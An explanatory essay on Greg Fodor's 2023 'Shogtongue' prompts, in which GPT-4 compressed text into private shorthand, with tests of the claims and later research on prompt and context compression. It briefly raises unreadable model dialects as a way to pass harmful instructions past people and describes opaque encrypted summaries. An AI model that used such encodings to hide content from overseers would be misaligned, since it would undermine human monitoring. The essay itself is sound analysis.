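# Greg Fodor on what large language models can do and how they behave

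## Who Greg Fodor is and what is known of his posts

Greg Fodor is a software engineer who has spent years building social virtual reality, in which people meet as avatars in a shared 3D space. He also posts on X, as @gfodor, about large language models (LLMs), the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT. Developers train LLMs on text to predict what comes next, and usually train them further to follow instructions. In his best-documented posts on the subject, from April 2023, Fodor shared prompts instructing GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to compress a text into a short string of abbreviations and symbols from which it could later reconstruct the original. He named this writing Shogtongue and took it as a sign that the model understands dialects of its own. It is much easier to test whether the compression works than whether such dialects exist.

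### From AltspaceVR to Jel

On Product Hunt, a site where people announce new software, Fodor describes himself as a co-founder of AltspaceVR. Eric Romo usually gets the credit for founding the company in 2013, and Voices of VR's *Using three.js to Create Social VR applications with AltspaceVR's JavaScript SDK* also calls Gavan Wilhite, the company's director of engineering, a co-founder. AltspaceVR made an application for virtual reality headsets where people could talk and play together as avatars. Its kit for outside developers let web programmers bring a game or a page into the shared room, while AltspaceVR's software handled voice chat, networking and synchronizing players' views.

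AltspaceVR ran out of money in July 2017. According to Voices of VR's *Reflecting Upon AltspaceVR's Technical Achievements Social VR Lessons Learned*, the company announced on 27 July that its investors would put in no more, and its users gathered for a farewell a week later. Microsoft bought the company before the end of the year. By then, Fodor and several colleagues were moving to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which had some early prototypes for avatars on the web and wanted to speed up the work.

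The result was Hubs, and Fodor's own part in it is clearer. Kent Bye (2019) interviewed him as the head of its engineering team in *Architecting for Privacy with Mozilla Hubs & the Open Web*. Fodor told Bye that the team first had to find out whether a browser could run a shared virtual space with live voice on the cheap mobile headsets of the day. After two or three months, it had a prototype in which a small group of people could see and hear each other as avatars. Around January 2018 the team decided to turn the prototype into a product, which Mozilla's *Enabling Social Experiences Using Mixed Reality and the Open Web* (2018) presented to the public that April as an experiment. Visitors could join a room from a phone, laptop or headset by clicking a link, without downloading anything.

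Much of what Fodor told Bye was about how little of this his team had to write. Browsers already had voice and video streaming built in, and volunteers had ported physics engines to the web, so Hubs could use one of those. He was also struck by how fast the work went. To try a change in an ordinary headset application, a developer has to recompile and repackage it, while on the web the developer refreshes the page. Mozilla kept running Hubs for some years after he left, then shut it down. Schultz's *Mozilla Ceases Support for Mozilla Hubs* reproduces the shutdown timeline that Mozilla published in February 2024. A community edition of the open-source code continues.

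Fodor left Mozilla to build Jel, a meeting tool for teams who play video games. Schultz tried it soon after launch and described it in *Jel* as a blocky, Minecraft-like landscape that visitors could enter without an account or password. Colleagues spoke through microphones and could add text, images, videos, documents or 3D models. Fodor meant people to leave it open all day, so he designed it to run quietly in the background and keep every object where users left it.

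The launch post that Schultz quotes is the longest published sample of how Fodor argues. He starts with what he saw users do. Most people in social virtual reality apps did fine with laptops and phones, he wrote, so "avatar chat, not VR, is the core thing that people benefit from". People who asked for sober virtual conference rooms almost never became regular users, no matter how many of their requests the developers met, while the regulars preferred whimsical avatars and fantastical scenes. He then made a much larger prediction, which he called the most controversial claim in the post: anyone who regularly met as an avatar with like-minded people would give up videoconferencing.

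### What he has posted about language models

Fodor's opinion of videoconferencing is better documented than his opinion of LLMs. The main contemporary report of his GPT-4 prompts is from Pirate Wires (2023), a technology and politics publication, which described them on 5 April 2023 and identified the poster only as @gfodor. Schultz gives the same handle as Fodor's on a Discord server for virtual-world enthusiasts. This is good evidence that the poster is Fodor the engineer, since the handle is distinctive and matches his name.

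Other people wrote about the same trick that week without mentioning Fodor. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI news every week, included a short section on GPT-4's compression in *AI 6 Agents of Change*, but credited nobody by name in its text. Fodor was one of several people sharing such prompts, and Pirate Wires traces his to an earlier experimenter, @VictorTaelin.

A search for his other posts on language models from 2022 to 2026, such as reactions to the launch of ChatGPT or to models after GPT-4, found none that a reliable source quotes and dates. He may well have written many, but only the April 2023 episode can be checked. That is too little to establish what he thinks of LLMs in general, whether he later changed his mind about Shogtongue, or how well he has judged new models over the years. His view of GPT-4 can't be inferred from his career building virtual worlds.

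Two other writers named Fodor, neither connected to Shogtongue, make the search harder. James Fodor wrote an essay on the limits of GPT-4 for the Effective Altruism Forum. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher, argued that human thought takes place in an inner language, which is easy to confuse with a claim about the private dialects of machines.

### Tokens, context windows and sessions

The reason to compress a text for a chatbot depends on how an LLM processes it. Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on these systems, explains that an LLM converts text into integers called tokens and predicts which tokens should come next. It does not process letters or words directly. A token often represents a common word or a fragment of a rarer one.

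To write a reply, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. In symbols, the probability of a whole reply x₁, x₂, …, xₙ to a prompt c is the product

P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The same prompt can therefore produce different replies on different attempts. When a model "decompresses" a string, it produces a likely continuation, as it does with any prompt. Unlike extracting a .zip file, this does not guarantee that the result is the original text.

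The length of a text in tokens can differ considerably from its length on the screen. Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before they train the model. The method behind GPT-4's tokenizer starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large sample of writing, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full, at roughly 100,000 entries for GPT-4. Common English words occur so often that they usually end up as single tokens. Misspellings and home-made abbreviations tend to be split into several tokens, so dropping the vowels from a long word can increase its token count.

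Emojis often take several tokens for the same reason. A basic emoji looks like one character, but the standard encoding stores it as four bytes, and the model handles it as two or three tokens unless it was frequent enough in the sample for all four bytes to merge. Some emojis are made of several others, such as the family of four, which can consist of four separate people and three invisible joining characters, for a total of 25 bytes. Symbols like these save room on X, which limits characters, but may not save room in a language model, which limits tokens.

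A low token count also doesn't guarantee that the model will handle a string well. Willison relays the case of the username " davidjl", with a leading space, which has its own token, number 23282, presumably left over from the days of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. When a user told GPT-4 to repeat the name, it answered "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The most likely explanation is that the name was common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the model, so GPT-4 had hardly any training on that token.

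A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 with a window of 8,192 tokens, and gave a few customers a version with about 32,000. A token is usually estimated at roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the standard window holds about 6,000 words, including both the user's text and the model's reply.

ChatGPT's apparent memory of a conversation came from the same window. Each time the user sent a message, the application passed the earlier messages to the model along with the new one. Once the conversation outgrew the window, the application had to drop part of it, normally the oldest part, and the model answered as if that part had never existed. A user who had explained a project at the start of a long conversation could later find the chatbot contradicting the explanation.

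In spring 2023, each new ChatGPT conversation started with no memory of earlier ones. Chatting with a model does not alter its network, and ChatGPT had no feature for looking up what a user had said in an earlier chat. In April 2023 the user therefore had to paste in whatever the model needed to know, and the fewer tokens that text took up, the more room it left in the context window for everything else. By 2025, both ChatGPT and Claude, the chatbot of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, could look up earlier chats. Willison got Claude to list its tools and found one that searches past conversations and another that retrieves recent ones. These features also work by putting old text back into the context window.

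## What Fodor posted about GPT-4 in April 2023, and what he claimed

Fodor was posting prompts for GPT-4 within a week of its launch. Pirate Wires (2023) reported one on 19 March, in which he told the model to name something that humanity lacks a good explanation for but could explain with existing knowledge, and then to write the explanation. It had to be new and "hard to vary", a standard the physicist David Deutsch uses for good explanations, meaning that the explanation stops working if a detail is changed. Pirate Wires quotes the prompt but no opinion from Fodor about the answers.

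About two weeks later, Fodor posted his compression prompts, which built on Victor Taelin's. Taelin, a programmer, had told GPT-4 to compress a passage about lambda calculus, a formal system for describing functions, to the length of a tweet. GPT-4 shortened the opening explanation that lambda calculus may be untyped or typed to `LmbC_untyped/typed`. Taelin pasted the result into a separate session, told the model that the abbreviations were its own, and asked it to reconstruct the original.

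### The shoggoth string

According to BGR's *ChatGPT Just Invented Its Own Language*, Fodor posted a string of characters on 4 April and requested that nobody enter it into GPT-4. Somebody did, and put the result on ShareGPT, a site for sharing chatbot conversations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT made up its own language to expand its memory* (2023) gives the string in full:

`2Pstory@shoggothNW$RCT_magicspell=#keyRelease^1stHuman*PLNs_Freed`

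GPT-4 responded with a short story about rebels fighting shoggoths, the huge, shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* that form eyes wherever they need them.

Most of this string is English without spaces, although BGR describes strings like it as seemingly random. Anyone who has heard of a shoggoth can pick out a story, a magic spell, a key, a release and the first human. The rebels are harder to find, and GPT-4 may have added them, as it might if a user gave it any short list of story elements. Neither BGR nor Digital Trends gives a longer text from which GPT-4 made the string, so their readers can't tell how much of the story came from such a text and how much GPT-4 added.

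On 5 April someone asked Fodor what to call the language, and he replied "Shogtongue". By then, people who followed AI had adopted the shoggoth as a joke about LLMs, often drawing it with a smiley-face mask to represent the polite chatbot. In *Report 7*, a newsletter on prompting, Albert connects the name with that imagery and mentions a rival name, "Shoggonese".

The same newsletter reproduces the most impressive result of that week, which came from Mckay Wrigley, not Fodor. Wrigley posted on 5 April that GPT-4 had compressed 70 lines of web page code from 794 tokens to 368, a saving of 54%, and restored it perfectly in a new chat. Wrigley at least counted tokens and used a new chat, but this was one example, and web page code contains a lot of standard phrasing that a model can fill in without being given it.

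### How the prompts work

To compress a text, the user pastes it after Fodor's first prompt. There Fodor asks GPT-4 to shorten the text to fit in a tweet, if possible, so that GPT-4 itself can reconstruct what the author meant. He adds, "This is for yourself", so people need not be able to read the result. GPT-4 may mix languages, abbreviate, and use symbols, emojis or "any other encodings or internal representations", as long as the result works in "a new inference cycle". Inference means running a trained model to produce text, so in practice this means a new session.

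Much of the wording of Fodor's prompt is close to Taelin's, though the comparison is only approximate because Taelin had lost his original prompt and published a reconstruction. Taelin told GPT-4 to keep all the information and get as close as possible to the original text, while Fodor asked it to preserve "the intention of the human who wrote" the text. Fodor's goal is much easier to meet, because a summary can preserve someone's intention while losing half the sentences, and failure is also harder to recognise.

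GPT-4 then returns one or more lines of shortened words and symbols. To use this string later, the user opens a new session and pastes it after a second prompt. In that prompt, the user tells GPT-4 that the text is compressed and "in your own language", so it should be able to decompress it.

Without the second prompt, GPT-4 would have to infer that the string is a shortened text and that the user wants the long version. The prompt also assumes that GPT-4 has its own language, a claim that later became controversial. A chatbot told that it has its own language will usually respond as if it does, just as it will usually talk like a pirate when told to, so its response is not evidence that such a language exists.

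Pirate Wires found that GPT-4 tended to return the original exactly in the session that produced the string, but that it took some trial and error in a different session or for a different user.

The perfect results in the first case prove very little, because the original text is still in the context window and the model will most likely copy it when asked for it. If the user replaced the compressed string with a row of asterisks and asked for the first message again, the model would probably still return it. Gilbert, Sandborn and colleagues avoided this problem in *Semantic Compression With Large Language Models*, when they tested GPT-4 at Vanderbilt University, by putting each compressed text in a separate conversation that did not contain the original.

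Even in a fresh session, GPT-4 may already know the text from its training. Pirate Wires compressed the full lyrics of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" and got back only a rough version. With the chorus alone, GPT-4 restored every word each time, across several sessions and users. Pirate Wires took this as a sign that shorter texts survive better, which may well be true. But that chorus is one of the most quoted on the internet, and GPT-4 had almost certainly seen it many times in training. It may have used the compressed string only to identify the song, then recalled the words. A better test would use a passage the user had just written.

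### Nguyen's longer conversations and the headlines

In a thread on 10 April, the writer Jeremy Nguyen suggested a more practical use for the trick. He wrote that ChatGPT forgets details once a chat exceeds about 8,000 words, and that Shogtongue "lets you extend conversations by 5-10x easily". He seems to have mistaken GPT-4's limit of 8,192 tokens for a word limit.

Nguyen stops before the context window is full and has GPT-4 compress the entire conversation. TechRadar's *ChatGPT made its own language to extend conversations, and it's getting freaky* quotes part of his prompt, in which he asks for a "lossless" version in "the minimum number of tokens" that an LLM could use as is to produce the same output. The user then pastes the compressed text into a new chat and carries on. Because the results weren't perfect, Nguyen recommended adding a sentence there to explain that the text is a compressed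 history of an earlier conversation.

Fodor's claim would require GPT-4 to compress a conversation repeatedly. If it compresses a full conversation into 800 tokens, the new chat has about 7,400 tokens left, so one round nearly doubles the total length. Reaching five times the original length takes about five rounds, and ten times takes ten or more. From the second round on, GPT-4 is compressing a conversation that begins with a compressed string, so it can't recover anything it dropped earlier, and any mistake it made can carry over into the next version.

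Continuing a conversation is also an easier test than restoring a text, because a chat can proceed smoothly with only the gist of what came before. The user may not notice that a detail is missing until the detail is needed.

Nguyen mentioned some limits. GPT-3.5, the older model behind the free version of ChatGPT, couldn't read the strings, and GPT-4 had trouble with them when developers reached it through its API, the interface that lets other software send text to the model. The second limit is odd if the strings are in GPT-4's own language, since the API was supposed to give access to the same model. Different settings or background instructions might explain it, or OpenAI may have been running slightly different versions. Or a few users may have tried it a few times and had mixed results.

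Technology sites led with the claim about language. BGR's headline was that ChatGPT had "just invented" one, Digital Trends wrote that it had made one up to expand its memory, and TechRadar added that things were "getting freaky". The articles mostly explain Nguyen's workaround for the context window. None of them reports an experiment testing whether the strings have a grammar or a stable vocabulary, which one would expect of any language. Albert had also announced that GPT-4 had developed its own language, but added that much more work was needed to see whether a "universal" one could be discerned.

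*This Week in AI (04/07/2023)* (Fowler, 2023) lists an early experiment by Malcolm Ocean, who concluded that GPT-4 probably had no secret compression language. Taelin himself dismissed talk of an alien language.

### What Fodor thought he had found

Fodor's claim differed from both Nguyen's and the headlines'. He made it in a post and in direct messages to Brandon Gorrell of Pirate Wires, who edited the exchange for length and clarity and published it on 5 April, five days before Nguyen's thread. By Gorrell's account of the post, Fodor found it interesting that compression "allows us to tease out domain-specific languages/dialects the model can speak", and did not think GPT-4's ability to compress and decompress text was the main lesson. He added that there were many "shogtongues".

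Programmers use "domain-specific language" for a small language designed for one kind of job, such as SQL for querying databases. SQL is very direct, so changing AND to OR in a query can turn a list of ten customers into a list of ten thousand. Fodor suspected that GPT-4 had picked up similarly direct languages. He called them "embedded", which suggests they were already in the model. The headlines instead described ChatGPT as inventing a single language, apparently on the spot.

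This makes his position harder to refute than a claim about compression. If GPT-4 restores a text badly, that counts against Nguyen's method, but Fodor could reply that the string still steered the model towards a particular kind of output with very few symbols. He wrote that a compressed prompt has "high *conceptual leverage* per token" and is therefore "a tool for rapid exploration". A user can change one piece of a string as short as the shoggoth one, run it again and see how the story changes.

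Fodor did not define conceptual leverage, but it probably means how much of the output's meaning depends on each token. If 20 tokens of Shogtongue produce the same story as 100 tokens of English, each Shogtongue token determines, on average, five times as much of the story. That only holds if the string is shorter in tokens, and Taelin found that his own compressed passage was longer than the original. Short prompts in plain English also have a lot of leverage. For example, replacing the last word of "write a story about a shoggoth" changes nearly everything in the story. For Fodor's idea to be interesting, a dialect would have to have more leverage than an English prompt of the same length.

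In his messages he put the idea mathematically. He said he could change one token and get "huge outsized results", "Like a basis vector vs. a non-basis vector." To see what this means, picture a vector as an arrow on a map. Take one arrow that points a kilometre east, e₁, and another that points a kilometre north, e₂. From a fixed starting point, you can reach any place v on the map by combining the two:

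v = a·e₁ + b·e₂

Only one pair of numbers, a and b, leads to each place. Mathematicians call such a set of arrows a basis, and each arrow in it a basis vector. This basis is useful because changing a moves you east or west without changing your north–south position.

Fodor seems to have meant that some tokens control the output in a similar way. In ordinary English, several words often support the same point, so changing one may have little effect or may change several things slightly. In a good dialect, one token might set the genre of a story and another the ending, and a user could change either without affecting the other.

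The comparison is mathematically loose. Basis vectors do not have outsized effects simply because they are basis vectors, since a basis can consist of very short arrows, and any arrow with a length above zero belongs to some basis. Fodor used the comparison to describe power, but it works better for separate control. Gorrell also uses it to describe power, writing that finding the "basis vector" tokens would let people explore and manipulate the language more efficiently because these tokens have the most influence on the result.

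Finally, Fodor argued that people could learn Shogtongue, which on his account GPT-4 first writes for itself. The language "could be reverse engineered", he told Gorrell, "and the model can teach it, so it becomes a dialect". Presumably a user would collect strings, vary them to see what each piece does, and ask GPT-4 to explain the rules. Eventually the user could write new strings directly, without compressing an English original.

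Fodor put this somewhat cautiously, writing that compression "seems like" a way to discover such languages and that there are "probably" a number of useful ones. He was proposing a research programme, and the passages Pirate Wires quotes contain no example of a dialect anyone had learned or of a particular token with the effect he described.

Gorrell made some of the stronger statements in the article. He said GPT may understand domain-specific languages better than written English, which goes further than Fodor's quoted remarks about steering the model more directly. He also raised the security concern that someone who knew such a dialect could use it to get harmful instructions to a model through people who didn't understand them.

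## Does the compression save space and keep the meaning?

Enthusiasts hoped that compressed prompts would save money and room in the context window. Albert pointed to Wrigley's web page code, which had shrunk by about half in tokens, and wrote that if others could reproduce this consistently, developers could send smaller requests to language models and pay less. But Taelin, whose experiment had started the trend, wrote that his own compressed text used more tokens than the original, and that plain, well-designed summaries should be the best way to fit large documents into the window. When people kept sharing his prompt, he called it silly and asked them to stop hyping it.

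### Characters and tokens

Taelin's passage on lambda calculus has 141 words, or about 840 characters. GPT-4 reduced it to about 185 characters, which fits in a tweet. For example, the sentence "On the other hand, typed lambda calculi allow more things to be proven" became `TypLmbC:prov➕`.

Text with fewer characters can still use more tokens, since "calculus" is probably a single token while `LmbC` is split into several. Taelin said the abbreviations and emojis made his string longer than the original.

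He is right about the mechanism, but his claim about this passage is doubtful. He gave no counts, and each of the original's 141 words needs at least one token. Even if all ten emojis in the string took three tokens each, the rest of the string would have to average about one and a half characters per token for the whole to use more tokens than the original. Abbreviations usually split into longer tokens than that. He may have been counting a different version, since the prompts he published were reconstructions.

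*Readability is mostly a waste of characters*, a LessWrong post from a few weeks later, gives better figures. Its author used an ordinary program instead of GPT-4 to cut words down to their stems ("machine" becomes "machin") and remove spaces and stopwords (very common words like "the" and "of"). A paragraph about Tolkien shrank by 46% in characters but only 14% in tokens.

A commenter then put the spaces back, and the token count fell further. Most words have a token that already includes the space before them, so deleting the space forces the tokenizer to use worse fragments. Cutting words to their stems also turned out to add tokens. Removing the stopwords had done all the work:

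| Version of the paragraph | Characters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 790 | 187 |
| Stems only, no stopwords or spaces | 428 | 160 |
| The same with spaces restored | 508 | 132 |
| Whole words, no stopwords | not given | 110 |
| Whole words, no stopwords or punctuation | not given | 87 |

The last version saves 53% of the tokens, about as much as Wrigley's code. It has no emojis, symbols or private abbreviations, and anyone who reads English can still follow it.

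GPT-4 did not restore the text intact from any of the versions. Given the stems, it turned a question about whether humans have "genuinely original ideas" into one about whether they have "a genuine origin for ideas". Given the 87-token version, it got that question nearly right but changed "no secret where he got his inspiration" into a claim that Tolkien himself had made no secret of it.

### How much GPT-4 could restore

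Other people's attempts at Shogtongue gave mixed results. Pirate Wires got back a rough version of a whole song and an exact copy of its chorus, though GPT-4 had probably memorized the chorus already. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT made its own 'Shogtongue' language to blow past the word limit* reports that ChatGPT, given Nguyen's exact prompt, usually just summarized the conversation. When it did produce an encoded string, it couldn't continue the conversation from that string in a new chat. Nguyen had warned that the method was unreliable.

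These are all anecdotes. Gilbert and colleagues tested this more systematically in the same spring, using excerpts from ten short stories, including Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery" and Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon". They had GPT-4 compress each excerpt, then decompress it in a separate conversation. They tried three kinds of prompt: a basic one that GPT-4 had written itself, one for lossless compression, and one for preserving only the meaning. For comparison they used Zlib, a standard compression program that always restores a text exactly.

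They measured the share of bytes saved and how far the restored text differed from the original in characters and in meaning. For characters, they used edit distance, which is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn the restored text into the original, scaled so that 0 means a perfect copy. For meaning, they had an OpenAI model convert both texts into vectors and calculated the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

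| Method | Bytes saved | Edit distance | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 82.5% | 0.510 | 0.923 |
| GPT-4, meaning only | 77.2% | 0.556 | 0.936 |
| GPT-4, lossless | 42.3% | 0.194 | 0.976 |
| GPT-3.5, lossless | 38.3% | 0.573 | 0.743 |
| Zlib, strongest setting | 46.9% | 0 | 1 |

When GPT-4 had to compress text losslessly, it saved less space than Zlib and still made mistakes. It could save around 80% only by discarding important information, as Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3.5 was worse, and its "compressed" version of one story was 71% longer than the original.

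They combined these figures into two scores. If C is the share of bytes saved, D the edit distance and S the similarity of meaning, then

Exact Reconstruction Effectiveness = 1 − log(C) × (1 − D)

Semantic Reconstruction Effectiveness = C × S

They then scaled each score so that the best method got 1. GPT-4's lossless prompt scored 0.945 on the exact measure, close to Zlib's score. Its meaning-only prompt scored 0.949 on the semantic measure, compared with 0.615 for Zlib.

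I would not put much weight on either score.

The exact measure gives higher scores to methods that compress less, because the logarithm of a fraction is negative. Zlib's weakest setting gets the top score of 1 and its strongest gets 0.981, although both restore the text perfectly. The semantic measure has the opposite problem, because a method that loses meaning can offset the loss in its score by discarding more text. GPT-4's basic prompt discarded the most text and scored highest.

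The similarity figures are also weaker evidence of preserved meaning than they appear. A vector for a whole excerpt mostly captures its subject and general content, so a restored story can score above 0.9 with several details wrong. The stories are well known, so GPT-4 may also have drawn on its training data to restore them. Its near-perfect restorations included "Flowers for Algernon" and Raymond Carver's "Cathedral".

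Gilbert and colleagues counted bytes, not tokens, and excluded emojis, which is the biggest gap in their study for the dispute with Taelin. Their results support the claim that GPT-4 could keep the gist of a text in far fewer characters, but don't establish how much room that saved in the context window.

### When compression pays

Even a string that is shorter in tokens can cost more than it saves, because GPT-4 has to read the original and write the string first. Suppose every token costs the same, whether the model reads or writes it. Compressing N tokens to C costs N + C, and each later use saves N − C. The number of uses needed to break even is therefore

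(N + C) / (N − C)

Compressing 1,000 tokens to 500 uses 1,500 tokens and saves 500 per reuse, so it breaks even at the third reuse. If GPT-4 only shortens the text to 860 tokens, the same 14% saving as in the Tolkien paragraph, compression uses 1,860 tokens and saves 140 per reuse, so it takes 14 reuses to break even. Wrigley's code, which shrank from 794 tokens to 368, would break even at the third reuse.

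This calculation leaves out the instructions. Developers also usually pay more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. If writing costs four times as much, the first example needs six reuses instead of three. A program that deletes stopwords uses no tokens, so it saves money from the first use.

The calculation also assumes that GPT-4 can work directly from the compressed string, but Fodor's second prompt has it write out the original first. In the first example, GPT-4 would read 500 tokens and write 1,000 every time, while pasting in the original would take only 1,000. The restored text also occupies the context window, so the user saves nothing. This kind of compression makes sense for getting a text past a character limit, or for a prompt that the model can follow without unpacking it.

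### Later research on compressed prompts

Researchers soon developed methods that rely less on a model's improvised shorthand. LLMLingua, from 2023, used a small language model to find easily predicted words, then deleted them. *Compression Method Matters* (2026) reports that LLMLingua compressed text up to twentyfold, with little loss on the tests its developers chose.

Its successor, *LLMLingua-2* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), started from a prompt very similar to Taelin's. The researchers told GPT-4 to compress a text so that it could reconstruct the original as closely as possible, but allowed it only to delete words. They banned abbreviations, emojis, new words and reordering because GPT-4 tended to reword the text and sometimes made things up. They then trained a much smaller model on the results to decide which words to keep. On meeting transcripts, this model cut the average prompt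 from 3,003 tokens to 970, while the share of questions answered exactly right fell only from 87.75% to 86.92%.

By 2026, several groups had gone back to symbols and tested them properly. In *SemanticZip*, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) compared formats on five texts, such as a request for a trip to Lisbon. A model that had not seen the original had to recover a list of facts from each version, with important facts counting for more. Measured with GPT-4's tokenizer, concise prose saved 19% of tokens and kept 96% of the weighted facts. Shorthand made of ordinary keyboard characters saved 46% and kept 80%. The emoji version saved 32% and kept 70%, worse than the shorthand on both measures. This was a small pilot, and Trukhina and Vashkelis wrote the texts and the answer key themselves, but it supports Taelin's complaint about emojis.

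Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Telegraph English*, gave the model a fixed grammar with about 40 symbols. An arrow, for instance, always means that one thing leads to another. They limited how many symbols could appear in a row because even GPT-4 had trouble with long chains. Their method cut tokens by 41.5% on average, but some short, dense texts grew, one by 57%. GPT-4.1 answered 99.1% of questions about the main facts correctly from the compressed text. The loss was greater on questions about details, where GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.3%. In one legal text, "30 calendar days" became `30D`, which no longer showed whether the deadline was in calendar or business days.

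The closest modern test of Fodor's kind of prompt is by Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*. They told models to stop worrying about human readers and mix languages, symbols and emojis. On a benchmark of long conversations, they compared the result with a normal summary of almost the same length:

| Text given to the model | Tokens per question | Correct answers |
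|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,820 | 64.8% |
| Plain summary | 1,366 | 61.1% |
| Unreadable shorthand | 1,382 | 62.5% |

The shorthand did slightly better than the summary, but the 1.5-point gap may be chance. In other tests, on long articles and meeting transcripts, it held up better than summaries as the compression increased. So Taelin's advice to use plain summaries was sensible in 2023, but it may not always be best for newer models.

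The loss of accuracy also varied a lot between models. On questions about long articles, GPT-5.4 scored 94.4% with the original text and 92.5% with its own shorthand. DeepSeek's model started from the same score and fell to 78.5%. It also used two and a half times as many reasoning tokens, which offsets part of the saving. DeepSeek's model may have compressed the articles more, so these results don't prove that it is worse at reading shorthand.

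### How chatbots and agents condense conversations now

Nguyen's problem of a full context window is now much less common in ordinary chats. According to AWS's *Compaction*, a guide for developers who use Claude through Amazon, one version of the feature starts condensing a conversation at 150,000 tokens by default. That is about 18 times the whole window of the standard GPT-4 in 2023. Compression is now needed mainly for agents, which can work on a task for hours and fill even a large window with code, search results and their own notes.

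Developers call the solution compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that Claude writes a summary on the server, which replaces the older part of the conversation. Besides saving space, another reason to do this is that the quality of the answers falls as a conversation grows. Claude's default instructions are to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The summaries in AWS's examples are in ordinary English.

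Compaction soon saves money because an application resends the conversation to the model with every new message. In AWS's sample figures, the model reads 180,000 tokens and writes a 3,500-token summary, and the next request contains 23,000 tokens. If every token costs the same, compaction breaks even by the second message.

OpenAI's version is harder to classify. The model's summary comes back as an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Because of the encryption, people can't tell whether it contains plain English, shorthand or something else. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, describes the item as preserving "the model's latent understanding", which suggests something other than an ordinary summary but doesn't confirm it. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, *Prune the Summary, Not the History*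 (2026) describes the condensed history as a natural-language checkpoint.

Some research methods do compress text into a form that people can't read. Gisting, for example, trains a model to compress a prompt into a few vectors, by up to 26 times. Unlike Shogtongue, this requires access to the network, so a user can't do it by typing a prompt into a chatbot. *Token Sugar* (2025) is closer to Taelin's own suggestion, a lookup table of one-token synonyms. It adds new tokens to a model's vocabulary to stand for common patterns in code.

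*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tests five compaction methods on four leading models, using long research and programming tasks. None consistently does better than letting the agent write its own summary. Even saving the full history to a file, so that nothing is lost, gives no consistent advantage.

The summaries still lose information, and it is hard to predict what they will leave out. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that the summaries' length and content become less stable as the conversation gets longer. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which tests twelve models, agents searching for information do worse when compaction comes later in the task, while coding agents do better.

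## Do language models have dialects of their own?

Fodor thought that compression exposed dialects already embedded in the model, that a single token in them could have outsized effects, and that the model could teach them to people. Taelin thought there were no such dialects. In the notes where he told people to stop hyping his prompt, he wrote that GPT-4 was just trying to make abbreviations and that "there is no alien language", though Fodor had never called it alien.

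GPT-4 learned its abbreviations, programming symbols and emojis from text that people wrote, and someone could call a mixture of these a dialect without contradicting Taelin. The disagreement is over whether the mixture does anything that ordinary shorthand doesn't. If Fodor is right, a model should be able to interpret text that people can't, changing one token of that text should alter the output more than a similar change in plain English, and people should be able to learn the system and write new text in it. Researchers have studied all three predictions, though none of the studies below used Shogtongue.

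Taelin's own example favours his view. GPT-4 shortened a clause about how evaluating untyped lambda-terms "need not terminate" to `untypLmb-term:may_not_term`. The letters `term` stand first for the noun "term" and then for "terminate", and a reader has to know English to tell which is which. The emoji `➕` means "more" both times it appears, but a student's lecture notes would use it consistently too. Natural languages also have ambiguous words, so the two uses of `term` don't settle the matter, but the compressed text looks a lot like improvised shorthand.

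### What is in the shoggoth string

Fodor's best-known string has 65 characters:

`2Pstory@shoggothNW$RCT_magicspell=#keyRelease^1stHuman*PLNs_Freed`

Of these, 46 belong to the readable English fragments, from `story` to `Freed`, and eight are punctuation. The other 11 characters are in four obscure pieces. `2P` could mean two paragraphs, two people or two players, and `NW` could be "new", "now" or "north-west". `RCT` usually stands for a randomized controlled trial, but before `_magicspell` it is more likely "recite". `PLNs` might be plans, planes or planets. A person can guess at these about as well as GPT-4 can, and neither's guesses can be checked without the original text.

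GPT-4 could supply much of the rest from general knowledge. In Lovecraft's novella, an ancient race breeds shoggoths as slaves, and the shoggoths rebel. The word `shoggoth` is therefore an obvious source for the rebels in GPT-4's story, who don't appear in the string. `Freed` implies captives, and the spell and the key suggest how they get out, so the string already provides a conflict, a magical object and an ending.

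Fodor may have been referring to the shoggoth meme about AI rather than to Lovecraft's monsters. *Meme in AI*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, describes a drawing of GPT-3 as a shoggoth that the X user Tetra posted on 30 December 2022, three months before Fodor's string. A magic spell that releases the shoggoth would be a natural joke about prompting. GPT-4, which had learned mostly from older text, wrote about Lovecraft's monsters. If Fodor did mean the joke, GPT-4's response impressed people even though it missed his meaning.

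### How to test the string

A proper test would start by running the unchanged string in perhaps 20 new sessions, because GPT-4 can write a different story each time. The tester would then change one fragment at a time, say `1stHuman` to `lastHuman` or `Freed` to `Eaten`, and run each new version 20 times too. Readers who don't know which prompt led to which story would record a few facts about each, such as the main characters, what the spell does, who goes free and how it ends.

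Let D(p, q) be the average number of recorded facts on which a story from prompt p differs from a separate story from prompt q. The effect of changing p to p′ is then

effect = D(p, p′) − D(p, p)

Without the subtraction, ordinary randomness would look like the power of a token.

The tester would make the same changes to a plain-English prompt with the same number of tokens, such as a request for a story in which someone recites a spell to free the first human from a shoggoth. If Fodor is right, the changes should affect the output more when made to the string than to the English prompt. The tester could also delete `2P`, `NW`, `RCT` and `PLNs` from the string. If the stories stayed much the same, GPT-4 was probably working from the English words left in the string.

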